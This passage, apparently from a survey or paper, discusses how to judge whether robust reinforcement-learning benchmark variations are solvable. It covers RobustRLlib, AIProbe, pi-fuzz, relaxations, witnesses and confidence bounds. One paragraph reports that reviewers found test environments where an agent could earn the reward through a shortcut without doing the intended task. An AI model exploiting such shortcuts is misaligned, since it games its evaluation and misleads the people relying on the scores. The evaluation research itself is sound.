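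A loss that all agents share is harder to interpret. Covering part of the camera image lowered relative robustness more than any other perturbation, to an average of 33%, and no model exceeded 44%. Delayed actions lowered the average to 48%. Chen, Li and colleagues describe these as "shared vulnerabilities". But the strongest setting covers 40% of the image, and if the covered part contains the object to be grasped, the best achievable score may fall too. A delay of five steps may likewise leave too little time to correct a grasp. The low scores of all seven models are consistent with either a shared weakness or a lower achievable score.

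The same problem affects any ranking of perturbation types by the damage they do. The models kept 78% of their success rate on average with extra objects on the table, and 33% with the covered image. The covered image therefore hurt these models more at these strengths, but that doesn't mean they handle clutter better than missing visual information, because the two perturbations may lower V*(θ) by different amounts.

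A perturbation can lower an agent's score without changing the robot or the room, for example by making the instruction ambiguous. One test removes descriptive words from the instruction but keeps the original success criterion. One of the 40 tasks is to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right one. Without "left" and "right", the instruction fits both arrangements, but only one counts as a success. An agent that relies on the instruction has to guess. An agent that remembers the task from training may still get it right, but this is little evidence that it understands ambiguous language.

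When a perturbation lowers every model's score, a model that loses less than the others can show that part of their loss was avoidable. Among the 21 models in *AgentRobustBench*, perturbations of the reward and of the environment's transitions caused the largest drops, regardless of the model's size or family. This alone could mean that the tasks had become harder for every model. But two models with 3 billion parameters, both trained on randomised environments, lost less under the reward perturbations than every other model of that size. At least some of the other 3-billion-parameter models' loss under those perturbations was therefore due to the models themselves, not to harder tasks. There was no similar exception under the transition perturbations.

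Researchers also need V*(θ) to tell whether a method has reached its limit. Suppose successive algorithms score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.63 in the corridor at p = 0.4. The last score is the best possible with 10 steps, so a researcher who blamed the slowing progress on the approach the algorithms share would be wrong. If the corridor allowed 15 steps, a score of 0.63 would be a third below the best possible.

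### RobustRLlib and its capability map

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, is a good test of these distinctions because it is large and aims to produce a "capability map" of where current algorithms remain effective and where they fail. It includes 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, and covers 273 perturbation configurations.

The main experiment compares 20 of the algorithms, 14 robust and six standard, on 220 configurations. Half of the configurations are for algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator (online), and half are for those that learn from a fixed dataset (offline). By default, Chen and colleagues train each agent on the unperturbed task and test it at four levels of increasing perturbation, Q1 to Q4. For the simulated hopping robot, gravity differs from normal by 10% at Q1 and 40% at Q4. Robust methods scored higher on average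 at every level, but both groups scored worse as the perturbations grew, and the robust methods' lead narrowed from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4.

The appendix on metrics defines the points. If R is an agent's mean raw score, its normalised score is:

S = 100 · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are fixed reference scores for each task, the same for all algorithms and perturbations. For the hopping robot, R_min is −20.27, from a random policy, and R_max is 3234.3, from an expert policy. A score of 50 at 1.4 times normal gravity thus means that the agent got halfway from the random score to the expert score at normal gravity. The formula doesn't use the best score possible at 1.4 times normal gravity.

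The upper references also differ in kind from task to task:

| Task | Upper reference score |
|---|---|
| Hopping robot | Published score of an expert policy |
| Lunar lander | Score of one learning algorithm, IQL, without perturbation |
| Car racing | The score that counts as solving the task |
| Robot arm reaching for a point | The maximum of the reward, 0 |
| Ball in a U-shaped maze | A limit on how many goals the ball can physically reach |

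The arm loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target. If it starts away from the target, its total reward can't reach 0, so even a perfect agent scores below 100. On the lunar lander, an agent that beats IQL scores above 100. The maze's limit comes closest to a best achievable score, but it stays at 5.5 goals even when the ball's motor has only 60% of its normal strength. The benchmark therefore doesn't estimate V*(θ) for perturbed tasks, and a fall in S combines the two bracketed terms of the decomposition.

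Robust methods score higher on average at every level, and that comparison holds even if some configurations can't be solved, because both groups faced the same ones. Their narrowing lead has several possible explanations. The robust methods may lose their advantage under large shifts. DR-SAC did best under changes of dynamics, but it trained with the hopping robot's gravity, body size and motor strength varying by at most 10%, so only Q1 is within its training range. The lead could also narrow because the highest achievable score falls, leaving less room for methods to differ. In the corridor, the best policy leads the one that wastes two steps by 0.318 at p = 0.4 and by 0.232 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 its lead is below 0.0002, because even the best policy almost always fails.

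Which explanation is more plausible depends on the task. Changing gravity by 40% probably leaves a simulated runner able to run, so much of the loss is likely to be regret. In one offline maze task, the motor has 5% of its normal strength at Q4 and the score is the number of goals reached in 300 steps, so the best achievable score very likely falls. The levels measure distance from normal, so they don't show which case applies. When the reaching arm's motor strength changes, Q3 means a tenth of the normal strength and Q4 means double, which an agent that knew about the change could offset by halving its commands.

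Perturbations also differ in how much information they leave the policy. On a battery-insertion task, image blur reduced one robot policy to 0.33 of its normal performance, though it changed the camera image by only 13%. A change in brightness altered the image seven times as much but barely lowered performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that what the robot sees matters more in this task than the physical shifts do, and their measurements support this for the tested policy. But blur can erase the detail needed to place a battery, while a brighter image keeps its edges, so some of the difference may come from limits that apply to any policy.

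The strongest conclusion in the benchmark concerns combined perturbations. Chen and colleagues tested what they considered the best online and the best offline robust algorithm on two tasks, and both fell below half their unperturbed scores. They attribute this to the "poor capability of algorithms in complex, multi-shift environments". One of the tasks, in which an arm pushes an object to a target, takes its perturbations from Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. The ranges in the benchmark are much wider than the originals:

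| Parameter, relative to normal | Peng and colleagues | RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the arm's links | 0.25 to 4 | 0.03 to 32 |
| Damping of the joints | 0.2 to 20 | 0.02 to 1,800 |
| Controller gain or motor strength | 0.5 to 2 | 0.18 to 5.7 |

The new limits match the old ones raised to the power of 2.5. There is good evidence that an agent could cope with the original ranges. Peng and colleagues trained a policy with memory on random draws from them, and it succeeded in 91% of simulated trials on a similar pushing task. A memoryless policy trained without randomisation succeeded in 51%, so an agent with memory could have avoided at least 40 points of that shortfall. That result doesn't carry over to an arm with 1,800 times the normal damping, which may hardly move in the 100 steps it has. Until someone finds a policy that copes with the wider ranges, or proves that none exists,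 the low scores on this task don't establish poor capability. The other task, with the hopping robot, is milder. Its link masses stay between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal, so low scores there are more likely to reflect a weakness of the algorithms, although the robot also has to withstand pushes and delays.

The capability map is useful as a record of which tested method scored highest under each shift, though the conditions were unequal. ATLA-SA-PPO, for example, led on perturbed observations and actions, but it has a memory of 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, against 2 million for standard PPO. The map can't show how far robust RL still has to go, because scores may collapse either when the algorithms are too weak or when the task can't be solved.

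### When only performance matters

A user of such a benchmark might reply that the cause of a low score doesn't matter. If a robot drops parcels on an icy loading dock, its owner has the same broken parcels whether or not a better policy exists. Gu and colleagues take a similar view, as they usually measure robustness by performance in the deployment environment.

The reply is correct when the question is whether to deploy an agent, or which of several to deploy, because that decision depends on J(π, θ) and not on V*(θ). Even the worst-case score, which easily fails to rank agents, can be the right measure here. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) study agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They prefer the worst-case score when performance must never fall below some level, as in surgery, and worst-case regret when the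 aim is to avoid decisions much worse than the best available. A surgical robot with a worst-case score of 0 should not be deployed, even if no other robot could do better.

The reply supports reporting the score itself rather than the drop, because the drop would favour the corridor agent that often stays put. It also requires test variations that resemble deployment in kind and frequency. If three in ten variations on a hand-made grid are unsolvable, a perfect agent averages 0.7 on that grid, but if such conditions make up only 1% of real use, the same agent succeeds 99% of the time in deployment.

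The reply does not apply to conclusions about algorithms, such as the claim that current methods are deficient, because these are claims about why a score is low. Nor does it help an owner who wants to improve a disappointing robot. For example, further training could raise the corridor agent's score at p = 0.4 from 0.55 to at most 0.633, whereas allowing it 15 steps instead of 10 would raise the best achievable score to 0.966.

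## Showing that a variation is solvable by finding a policy that succeeds

The most direct way to show that a variation is solvable is to find a permitted policy that scores at least λ in it. Such a policy is a witness, because V*(θ) can't be lower than its score. It doesn't have to be the best policy, and it can be obtained by any method.

A variation is unsolvable only if every permitted policy fails, and a failed policy rules out only itself. Failures therefore prove a variation unsolvable only when someone has tried every permitted policy. At the door with the six-digit code, 900,000 different wrong guesses still leave 100,000 codes, one of which works.

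In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built test environments for AI agents that edit code, fill in spreadsheets and do similar work, and required a reference solution for each one. They then audited nine environments in which every agent they tested had failed, and found that the reference solution passed in all nine.

A witness has to reach λ in expectation, so one lucky episode isn't enough unless the environment is deterministic.

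### Avoidable failures

In research on automated planning, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, made the existence of a better policy part of the definition of an error. They test a policy π by starting it from many different states. A state s is a bug in π if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

where V^π(s) is the policy's value from s and V*(s) is the best value that any policy can achieve from there. The difference is the policy's regret, with the starting state in place of θ. If the value is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a bug is a failure from a state where another policy would have succeeded. The value can also be the cost of the plan, in which case a policy that takes a needlessly long route has a bug too.

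Deciding whether a state is a bug is at least as hard as optimal planning, because it requires knowing whether the policy could have done better from that state. But people train policies mostly for problems where planning is infeasible. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore look for test oracles, which are checks that confirm some bugs and may miss others.

Planning researchers have many methods for putting bounds on V*(s). An optimistic bound h(s) is at least as good as V*(s), and a pessimistic bound H(s) is at most as good. For scores, where higher is better, the central proposition is:

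If H(s) > V^π(s), then V*(s) − V^π(s) ≥ H(s) − V^π(s) > 0.

Suppose an agent scores 0.3 and the pessimistic bound H(s) is 0.7. The best possible score, V*(s), is at least 0.7, so the agent's regret is at least 0.4. An optimistic bound of 0.9 alone would not establish any regret, because V*(s) could still be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. A pessimistic bound usually comes from a policy that achieves it, so confirming a bug this way means finding a better policy.

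Steinmetz and colleagues also asked whether comparing s with a second state s₀ could help, much as a benchmark compares θ with θ₀. Suppose the agent scores 0.60 from s₀ and 0.65 from s, while the best score is at most 0.7 from s₀ and at least 0.9 from s. The best score is at least 0.2 higher from s than from s₀, but the agent's is only 0.05 higher, so the agent must have regret in s. The bound of 0.9 already implies this, because the agent scored only 0.65 from s. They prove that H(s) alone confirms any bug that such a comparison confirms. So if we have only bounds, a good score in θ₀ can't replace a witness in θ. The theorem doesn't cover other knowledge, such as that one environment is an easier version of the other.

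The experiments used neural-network policies called ASNets on ten planning domains, with test states generated by random walks. One oracle, Lookahead, tries the possible actions up to two steps ahead from a test state s, then runs the policy under test from each resulting state. If the policy reaches the goal from one of those states but not from s, then s is a bug, because the first actions followed by the agent's own policy reach the goal from s.

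In domains where every action can be undone, every test state is solvable, so every failure is a bug. For three domains with dead ends, Steinmetz and colleagues programmed a perfect check by hand. In the tenth domain, Gripper, the policy never failed. The results for the other nine were:

| Domain | Failures that were avoidable | Failures that Lookahead confirmed as avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100% | 97.8% |
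| Storage | 100% | 88.5% |
| Satellite | 100% | 88.2% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 65.3% |
| Scanalyzer | 100% | 40.7% |
| VisitAll | 100% | 19.8% |
| Floortile | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Spanner | 0% | 0% |

In MatchingBlocksworld, almost 99% of the failures came from states where no policy could have succeeded, so counting them as errors would have wrongly blamed the policy. In VisitAll, treating the lack of a witness as proof of unsolvability would have wrongly excused four in five failures.

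For plan costs, Steinmetz and colleagues compared Lookahead with two other oracles. Aras, an existing tool, searches for a lower-cost version of the policy's own plan. It confirmed bugs in more of the solved test states than Lookahead did in MatchingBlocksworld (60% against 8.3%), but in fewer in Blocksworld (20.1% against 49.0%). The other oracle retraces the random walk to its starting point and runs the policy from there. It never confirmed bugs in more than 5% of the solved test states, because going back to the start rarely costs less than following the policy's original plan.

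Finding a better policy can be quick when it only has to avoid danger. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, call a state safe if some policy avoids all danger from there, whatever the random outcomes. A policy that accelerates a car towards a wall has a bug, but a collision that no driver could prevent doesn't count as one. Their search usually found a safe alternative in a fraction of a second, often a policy that moves in a loop and never reaches danger. Proving that no safe policy existed required exploring all the alternatives, and the hardest cases were of this kind.

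Jain and colleagues also tried a narrower search, limited to policies that depart from the agent's choices at most once or twice per run. This search was no faster at confirming bugs, and it confirmed far fewer of them, partly because a loop repeats its departure from the agent's policy on every round and soon exceeds the limit.

### Specialist policies

When planning is impractical, a researcher can train a specialist policy on the variation, as Lanier and colleagues did for a grid of parameter settings. A specialist doesn't have to compromise between variations, so it has a better chance of reaching λ than a robust policy. But if a different specialist succeeds on each variation, that doesn't show that the set is jointly solvable.

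Most of the effort goes into training. Standard PPO in RobustRLlib trains for 2 million steps, so training one specialist for each of the 110 online configurations would take 220 million steps. If a specialist fails, its variation could still be solvable, because training may have stopped too early or the agent may never have reached the reward.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use a pool of policies to check that test cases are solvable. For each of four simplified Atari games, they trained more than 100 PPO policies for 200 million steps each. A test case is a game state plus a key that fixes all later random events. A policy fails the case if its game ends within ten steps. They keep a case only if at least one policy in a selection set, typically 15 strong ones, passes it, and they rate its difficulty by the share that fail.

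The share of candidate cases that the pool confirmed as solvable ranged from 38% in Space Invaders to about 90%. Because their policies are so strong, Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining cases are unsolvable. That may be right, but all the policies came from the same learning algorithm and could share weaknesses.

The benchmark's version of Breakout has three actions and no randomness, so there are only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions. A computer could easily try them all to determine whether each remaining variation is solvable.

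Filtering with a pool also limits how hard a test suite can be. If all 15 policies fail a solvable case, the filter discards it along with the impossible ones. The remaining cases can reveal an agent's mistakes only on tasks that at least one of those policies can do. A pass also proves solvability only for the random events that the key fixes.

### Planners with access to the simulator

A search planner tries out actions in the simulator until it reaches the goal, so it needs no training. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses one to separate an agent's mistakes from impossible tasks. The paper's tool, AIProbe, treats the agent as a black box and uses only its behavior on each task.

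AIProbe generates its tasks by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each parameter into equal intervals and draws a value from each. In Lava, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava, the grid is 3 to 50 cells wide and the number of lava tiles ranges from zero to the number of cells. Using 100 intervals gives 100 environments that cover both ranges evenly. AIProbe then samples starting points, goals and object positions in the same way. Each random seed produces 10,000 tasks.

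For each task, the planner estimates the distance to the goal by adding the differences in each coordinate, measured in intervals. From (32, 23) to (13, 2) on a 32-by-32 grid, the estimate is 59 + 65 = 124. The planner then draws random sequences of 124 actions and runs them in the simulator. From the end of a sequence, it estimates the distance again and repeats the process, up to a maximum depth. If it reaches a forbidden state, such as a crash, it backtracks and tries another path.

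If this search fails, AIProbe is supposed to run a breadth-first search, which covers every state reachable in one action, then in two, and so on. If the environment is deterministic and the breadth-first search covers every reachable state without finding the goal, the task is impossible.

AIProbe records an agent error if the planner solves a task that the agent fails, and an environment error if the planner finds no solution. Mehta and colleagues applied it to five domains. Besides Lava, these were ACAS Xu, in which an aircraft avoids a collision; Cooperative Navigation, in which three agents each have to occupy a landmark; the game Flappy Bird; and a two-legged walker. The results for the unmodified agents, averaged over ten seeds, were:

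| Domain | Solved by the planner | Judged infeasible | Sum | Agent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,974.8 | 25.2 | 10,000 | 262.7 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 9,938.7 | 47.8 | 9,986.5 | 98.2 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375.4 | 932.8 | 2,308.2 | 268.3 |
| Lava | 3,185.0 | 6,815.0 | 10,000 | 0 |

The Lava agent failed 68% of its tasks, but only because those tasks were infeasible. So many were infeasible because about half of the sampled grids were more than half lava. Mehta and colleagues also tested three deliberately flawed versions of the agent, including one that couldn't perceive lava. Each failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 feasible tasks.

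The table omits the walker because the planner can't handle its physics engine, which is not fully deterministic. The walker failed about 7,880 of its 10,000 tasks, and AIProbe can't identify which of those failures were avoidable.

Two of the sums fall short of 10,000. Flappy Bird is missing about 7,700 tasks because the search ran out of time. At the limit of 1.5 hours per task, those searches took roughly 11,500 hours per seed without establishing whether the tasks were solvable. Cooperative Navigation is missing 13.5 tasks, probably for the same reason.

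The error counts are harder to reconcile. For the unmodified ACAS Xu agent, infeasible tasks and agent errors add up to 287.9 failures. But the paper reports a total of 53.7 when it compares AIProbe with other testing tools, and 483.0 when it compares AIProbe's tasks with tasks written by a language model. Infeasible tasks account for between 5% and 47% of the failures, depending on which total is right.

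The weakest step in AIProbe is the verdict of infeasibility. Its planner samples action sequences up to a limited depth, so it can give up on a task that has a solution. Mehta and colleagues compared it with breadth-first search alone on 10,000 tasks per domain, with a limit of 30 minutes per task:

| Domain | Method | Solved | Infeasible | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Breadth-first | 9,975 | 3 | 22 |
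| ACAS Xu | AIProbe | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
| Cooperative Navigation | Breadth-first | 9,872 | 0 | 128 |
| Cooperative Navigation | AIProbe | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Flappy Bird | Breadth-first | 1,411 | 20 | 8,569 |
| Flappy Bird | AIProbe | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |
| Lava | Breadth-first | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| Lava | AIProbe | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |

In Lava, AIProbe and breadth-first search agree completely. The largest grid has 2,500 cells and four directions to face, so breadth-first search can cover every state, and the verdicts are reliable. In Flappy Bird, AIProbe judged 817 tasks infeasible, but breadth-first search proved only 20 infeasible. If a completed breadth-first search had confirmed each of the 817, the same search should have confirmed far more than 20 by itself. At least 797 of these verdicts are therefore unproven, as are at least 19 of the 22 in ACAS Xu and all 34 in Cooperative Navigation.

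A search timeout is also poor evidence that a task is impossible. In Cooperative Navigation, AIProbe solved at least 67 of the 128 tasks on which breadth-first search had timed out. Wrongly judging a task infeasible favours the agent, because AIProbe then attributes the agent's failure to the environment.

The agent under test can sometimes show that a task is solvable when the planner found no solution. In the comparison with other testing tools, the Flappy Bird agent failed 7,992 of 10,000 tasks, so it completed about 2,000. If these are the same tasks on which the planner found only 1,375 solutions, the agent's successes show that at least 600 more are solvable.

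A planner can also screen tasks before anyone tests an agent on them. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), which tests a robot that combines learned skills, reports that a scripted planner completed twelve new test cases before the evaluation began. In two layouts with a drawer, both the robot and the planner failed, and the paper concludes that the learned skills may not be to blame for every failure. Whether those two layouts can be solved remains unknown, since a scripted planner can have weaknesses of its own.

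Access to the simulator can produce false witnesses when events are random. In the corridor, a planner with this access can restore the state after every slip and try again with a new random draw. It will soon record six successful moves in a row, even at a slip probability of 0.9, where the best policy almost always fails. The recorded actions are a witness only if they reach λ in new episodes without restoring the state.

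*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) studies robot controllers that predict the results of their actions. In each of 48 recorded situations, the experimenters restored the simulator, tried 16 different opening moves and let the same controller finish the task. At least one opening led to success in 79.2% of the situations, whereas an opening picked at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. The successes show that many of the situations could still be solved. But reaching 79.2% requires seeing how each opening turns out before choosing one, which a robot can't do.

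### Controllers that know more than the agent

Researchers can often write a controller that solves a variation by giving it information that the agent lacks, such as the exact positions of all objects or a map of the building. Its success shows that agents with the same information can solve the variation, but not that agents without it can.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Poisoned Doors. One door opens with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a penalty of 2. An expert that knows which door is good always earns 2. Without that knowledge, the best policy is to enter the code and take 1. If the threshold λ is 1.5, the expert reaches it, but no policy limited to the agent's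 information can.

Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such experts "impossibly good" in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*. The extra information matters in Poisoned Doors because the good door changes from episode to episode. If the variation fixed the good door's position, a policy could open that door every time without the extra information, and the expert's score would show that the variation is solvable.

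Giving the expert extra information also does no harm if the agent can find it out in time. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a line and the goal is at one of the two ends. Say each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see only one step ahead. An expert that knows which end has the goal needs 10 steps. An agent that doesn't know can walk 9 steps to the right, check whether the goal is at that end and, if not, walk 19 steps to the left end, for a total of 28. With a limit of 28 steps, both always succeed. With a limit of 20 steps and the goal equally likely to be at either end, the expert still always succeeds, but the agent can't succeed more than half the time.

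A controller with extra information can also serve as a teacher for a student that learns to imitate it using only the agent's observations. If the student reaches λ, it is a valid witness. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, describe this as requiring less computation than ordinary RL without the extra information. But in Poisoned Doors with four doors, a student that imitates the expert learns to pick at random among the three doors without a code and scores −2/3 on average, although a score of 1 was available. A student's failure, like a specialist's, therefore doesn't establish whether the variation is solvable.

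### Demonstrations and reference solutions

A person can show that a perturbed task is solvable by steering the robot through it. This takes human time instead of computing time, and it may succeed where a learning algorithm never finds the reward. But the person often has information that the robot lacks. For example, an operator who watches the robot directly can place a battery even when the robot's camera image is blurred, so the demonstration doesn't show that the task is solvable from the blurred image. An operator may also have more time to decide than the robot has.

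A recording made in the unperturbed environment shows that the perturbed one is solvable only if it also succeeds when replayed there. Replay can fail even without a perturbation. *MANGO* (2026), a study of automated tests for robot-control models, replayed recorded demonstrations in a simulator and found that small differences in contacts and object positions occasionally changed what happened next. A recording that fails on replay may need only small corrections, which a policy that reacts to its observations can make, unlike a fixed list of actions.

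Software tasks often come with a written reference solution. Huang and colleagues run every new test twice before using it, once with the reference solution, which must succeed, and once with an agent that does nothing, which must fail. Over 1,451 rounds of test building, these runs eliminated 349 candidates. A separate AI reviewer then rejected another 638 that had passed.

The reviewer's most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned the reward without doing the intended task. A policy that takes such a shortcut reaches λ, so the variation is solvable by definition, but the policy's score doesn't show whether the intended task can be done. In 220 rounds, the instructions left out a rule that the agent needed. The writer of a reference solution may know the missing rule, and the solution then has the same defect as an expert with extra information.

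### How many runs a witness needs

When outcomes are random, a score measured over a limited number of episodes may be higher than the policy's true expected score. A claim that the policy reaches λ therefore needs a margin for luck. If every episode has a score between 0 and 1 and the episodes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true score:

lower bound = m − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

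Here m is the average score, n is the number of episodes and α is the accepted risk that the bound is too high. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3.

In the corridor at a slip probability of 0.3, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.850. If it succeeds in 850 of 1,000 episodes, the margin is 0.039 and the lower bound is 0.811, which is above a threshold of 0.8. With 85 successes in 100 episodes, the margin is 0.122 and the bound is only 0.728, so 100 episodes aren't enough to show that the variation is solvable. A policy whose true success rate was exactly 0.8 would succeed in 85 or more of 100 episodes about 13% of the time. At an observed rate of 0.85, it takes 600 episodes for the bound to reach 0.8.

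Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1. When each episode is either a success or a failure, the exact binomial bound is tighter. For 85 successes in 100 episodes it is about 0.78, which still isn't enough. For returns on another scale, the margin in Hoeffding's formula must be multiplied by the width of the range of possible returns, so that range must be known.

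Testers often use far fewer runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes running an agent, typically 10 to 50 times, and checking whether its raw success rate reaches a threshold. With 10 runs and a threshold of 80%, a policy with a true success rate of 70% passes 38% of the time. Even 10 successes in 10 runs give a lower bound of only 74% by the exact method, and raising that bound above 80% takes 14 successes in a row. Huang and colleagues ran their agents 18 times each on a fixed set of five environments. The best agent succeeded 14 times, which gives a 95% interval of 55% to 91% for its success rate.

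Choosing the best of several candidate policies makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose 20 policies each have a true success rate of 0.7 and each gets 10 runs. The probability that at least one of them succeeds all 10 times is 44%. If researchers choose among K candidates and use the same runs to confirm the winner, they need to replace α with α/K:

lower bound = m − √( ln(K/α) / (2n) )

If a policy is the best of 20 candidates, 850 successes in 1,000 runs give a lower bound of 0.795 on its success rate, which is below 0.8. The bound would be 0.811 for a single policy, and it stays above 0.8 for up to seven candidates. K must count every policy that could have been selected, such as earlier checkpoints of the same training run.

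The correction is unnecessary if the researchers choose the best policy on one set of runs and then test it on new ones. They have to fix the number of new runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the bound exceeds λ will sometimes succeed by luck. The new runs also need random seeds that were not used in training, since a specialist may have adapted to the ones it trained on.

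If a benchmark has 200 variations that are all slightly below the threshold, tests at 95% confidence could wrongly confirm up to 10 of them on average. Using α = 0.05/200 for each test limits the risk of any false confirmation to 5%. At an observed success rate of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.8, this raises the number of runs needed per variation from 600 to 1,659.

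## Inferring solvability from an easier or similar variation

Testing a benchmark with 200 variations at 1,659 runs each takes about 330,000 runs and requires a policy that succeeds in each variation. Much of this work is unnecessary if we know how the variations are related, because one successful policy can then show that many of them are solvable. A designer can also start from an existing solution and build new variations that it solves.

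### Relaxations

Software testers often don't know a program's correct output. In metamorphic testing, they run the program on two related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros et al., 2022) applies this idea to learned policies. If an agent fails in one situation but succeeds in a harder version of it, the failure was avoidable.

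By their definition, a state t is easier than a state s, or "relaxes" it, if for every policy π_s there is a policy π_t that succeeds from t with every random seed for which π_s succeeds from s. A state here includes the positions of all obstacles, so s and t can represent two variations of the same task.

If t relaxes s, then V*(t) is at least V*(s). Now suppose that an agent π scores lower in t than in s:

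J(π, t) < J(π, s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ V*(t)

The first inequality is the test result. The second holds because no policy can score more than V*(s) in s, and the third follows from the relaxation. The agent's regret in t is therefore at least J(π, s) − J(π, t). If a self-driving car avoids crashing in 90% of episodes in heavy traffic but in only 70% with one vehicle fewer, a better policy could lower its 30% crash rate in the lighter traffic by at least 20 percentage points.

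The agent's success in s serves as a witness, so nobody has to find a better policy for t. The theorem by Steinmetz and colleagues about comparing two states doesn't rule this out, because a relaxation directly links the best scores in s and t.

An avoidable failure doesn't always mean that the variation is solvable, because V*(t) may still be below λ. Showing that t is solvable requires a policy that reaches λ in s. That policy may fail in t, because the definition allows π_t to differ from π_s. For example, a robot that has learned to follow the vehicle ahead may fail when the road is empty.

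In the corridor, lowering the slip probability is a relaxation. If the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and an attempted move fails when the number is below p, then every move that succeeds at p = 0.3 also succeeds at any smaller p with the same numbers. A robot that always tries to move therefore succeeds at the smaller p whenever any policy would have succeeded at 0.3. Since the best policy scores 0.850 at p = 0.3, the corridor is solvable at λ = 0.8 for every p from 0 to 0.3. Allowing more steps is also a relaxation, so the same witness works for all these slip probabilities with 10 or more steps.

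### π-fuzz

Eniser and colleagues built π-fuzz, a tool that looks for avoidable failures in this way. It needs a simulator in which the tester can set the state and the random seed. π-fuzz first collects a pool of test states with random walks, keeping a new state only if it is far enough from those already in the pool. It then makes up to 500 slightly harder versions of each state and runs the agent on them. If the agent does better on a harder version than on the original, π-fuzz reports a bug.

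The changes have to be small, because the comparison requires a success and an agent that fails in the original state is unlikely to succeed in a much harder one.

The experiments used three games. In Highway, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without hitting other traffic. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land on its legs, and in BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The table gives the number of bugs that π-fuzz confirmed when it tried one random seed per state, averaged over eight test runs of up to 24 hours.

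| Game | Easier version | Harder version | Bugs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance | 71.2 |
| LunarLander | Lower the ground | Raise the ground | 59.1 |
| BipedalWalker | Smooth the ground | Roughen the ground | 13.3 |

Highway is small enough to compute which failures were avoidable. There were 79.8 on average, and π-fuzz found 89% of them. It can also create easier versions of states that the agent handles well and report those where the agent fails, which added many more bugs in all three games. In LunarLander, a separate search showed that at least half of the agent's failures in the test pool were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a bug would have greatly overstated the number of mistakes the agent made.

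The bugs in the table are seed-specific. The agent failed with a particular seed, but another policy would have succeeded with the same seed. In the coin-toss task, even an agent that plays perfectly has such bugs, because it makes the wrong call for about half the seeds. Eniser and colleagues therefore treat these bugs as a quick substitute for real ones. In LunarLander, they estimated the agent's failure rates from 50 runs in each state, and 98% of the seed-specific bugs also counted as real bugs by these estimates.

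Using the same seed for the easier and harder runs helps only if the random events match. If a simulator draws one random number for each car, removing a car can shift all the later draws and change the rest of the traffic. The agent might then succeed in the "harder" run only because it met different cars.

π-fuzz can also look for real bugs directly, by comparing failure rates over 50 runs for every harder version. In Highway this gave 553.2 bugs on average, against 588.7 by exact computation. But with up to 500 comparisons per state, luck becomes a serious problem. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of runs from the original state and in 20% from every harder version. If 5 of the 50 original runs fail, each harder version has about a 2% chance of producing fewer than 5 failures. Among 500 harder versions, at least one almost certainly will, and π-fuzz would report a bug even if no policy could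 do better. A tester can avoid this by repeating the successful comparison with new seeds.

### Finding relaxations automatically

Eniser and colleagues chose their relaxations by hand. For planning problems with a complete written description of the actions and their effects, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive them automatically. They compute a number D(s, t) that satisfies

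D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

where h*(s) is the cost of the cheapest plan from s, or infinity if there is none. Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues (2023), in *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions*, give a short example. If s has a plan that costs at most 5 and t is cheaper by at least 2, then t has a plan that costs at most 3. An agent that finds no plan from t, or only one that costs more than 3, has a bug there.

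D can also be negative, so t can be harder than s. Suppose s is the same as t with one obstacle removed, and going around the obstacle adds at most 4 to the cost of a plan. If s has a plan of cost 5, t has one of cost at most 9. Knowing that a state is only slightly harder than a solvable one is enough to show that it is solvable too.

How well these inferences work depends on the problem. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) tested them on states from which a neural-network policy had failed to reach the goal. In Transport, a delivery problem, comparing states proved 91.5% of the failures avoidable, while a search planner proved 64.9%. In Blocksworld, where the agent stacks blocks, the figures were 5.3% and 27.3%. Combining both methods with a short lookahead search and other policies from the same training process proved 99.3% avoidable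 in Transport and 75.0% in Blocksworld.

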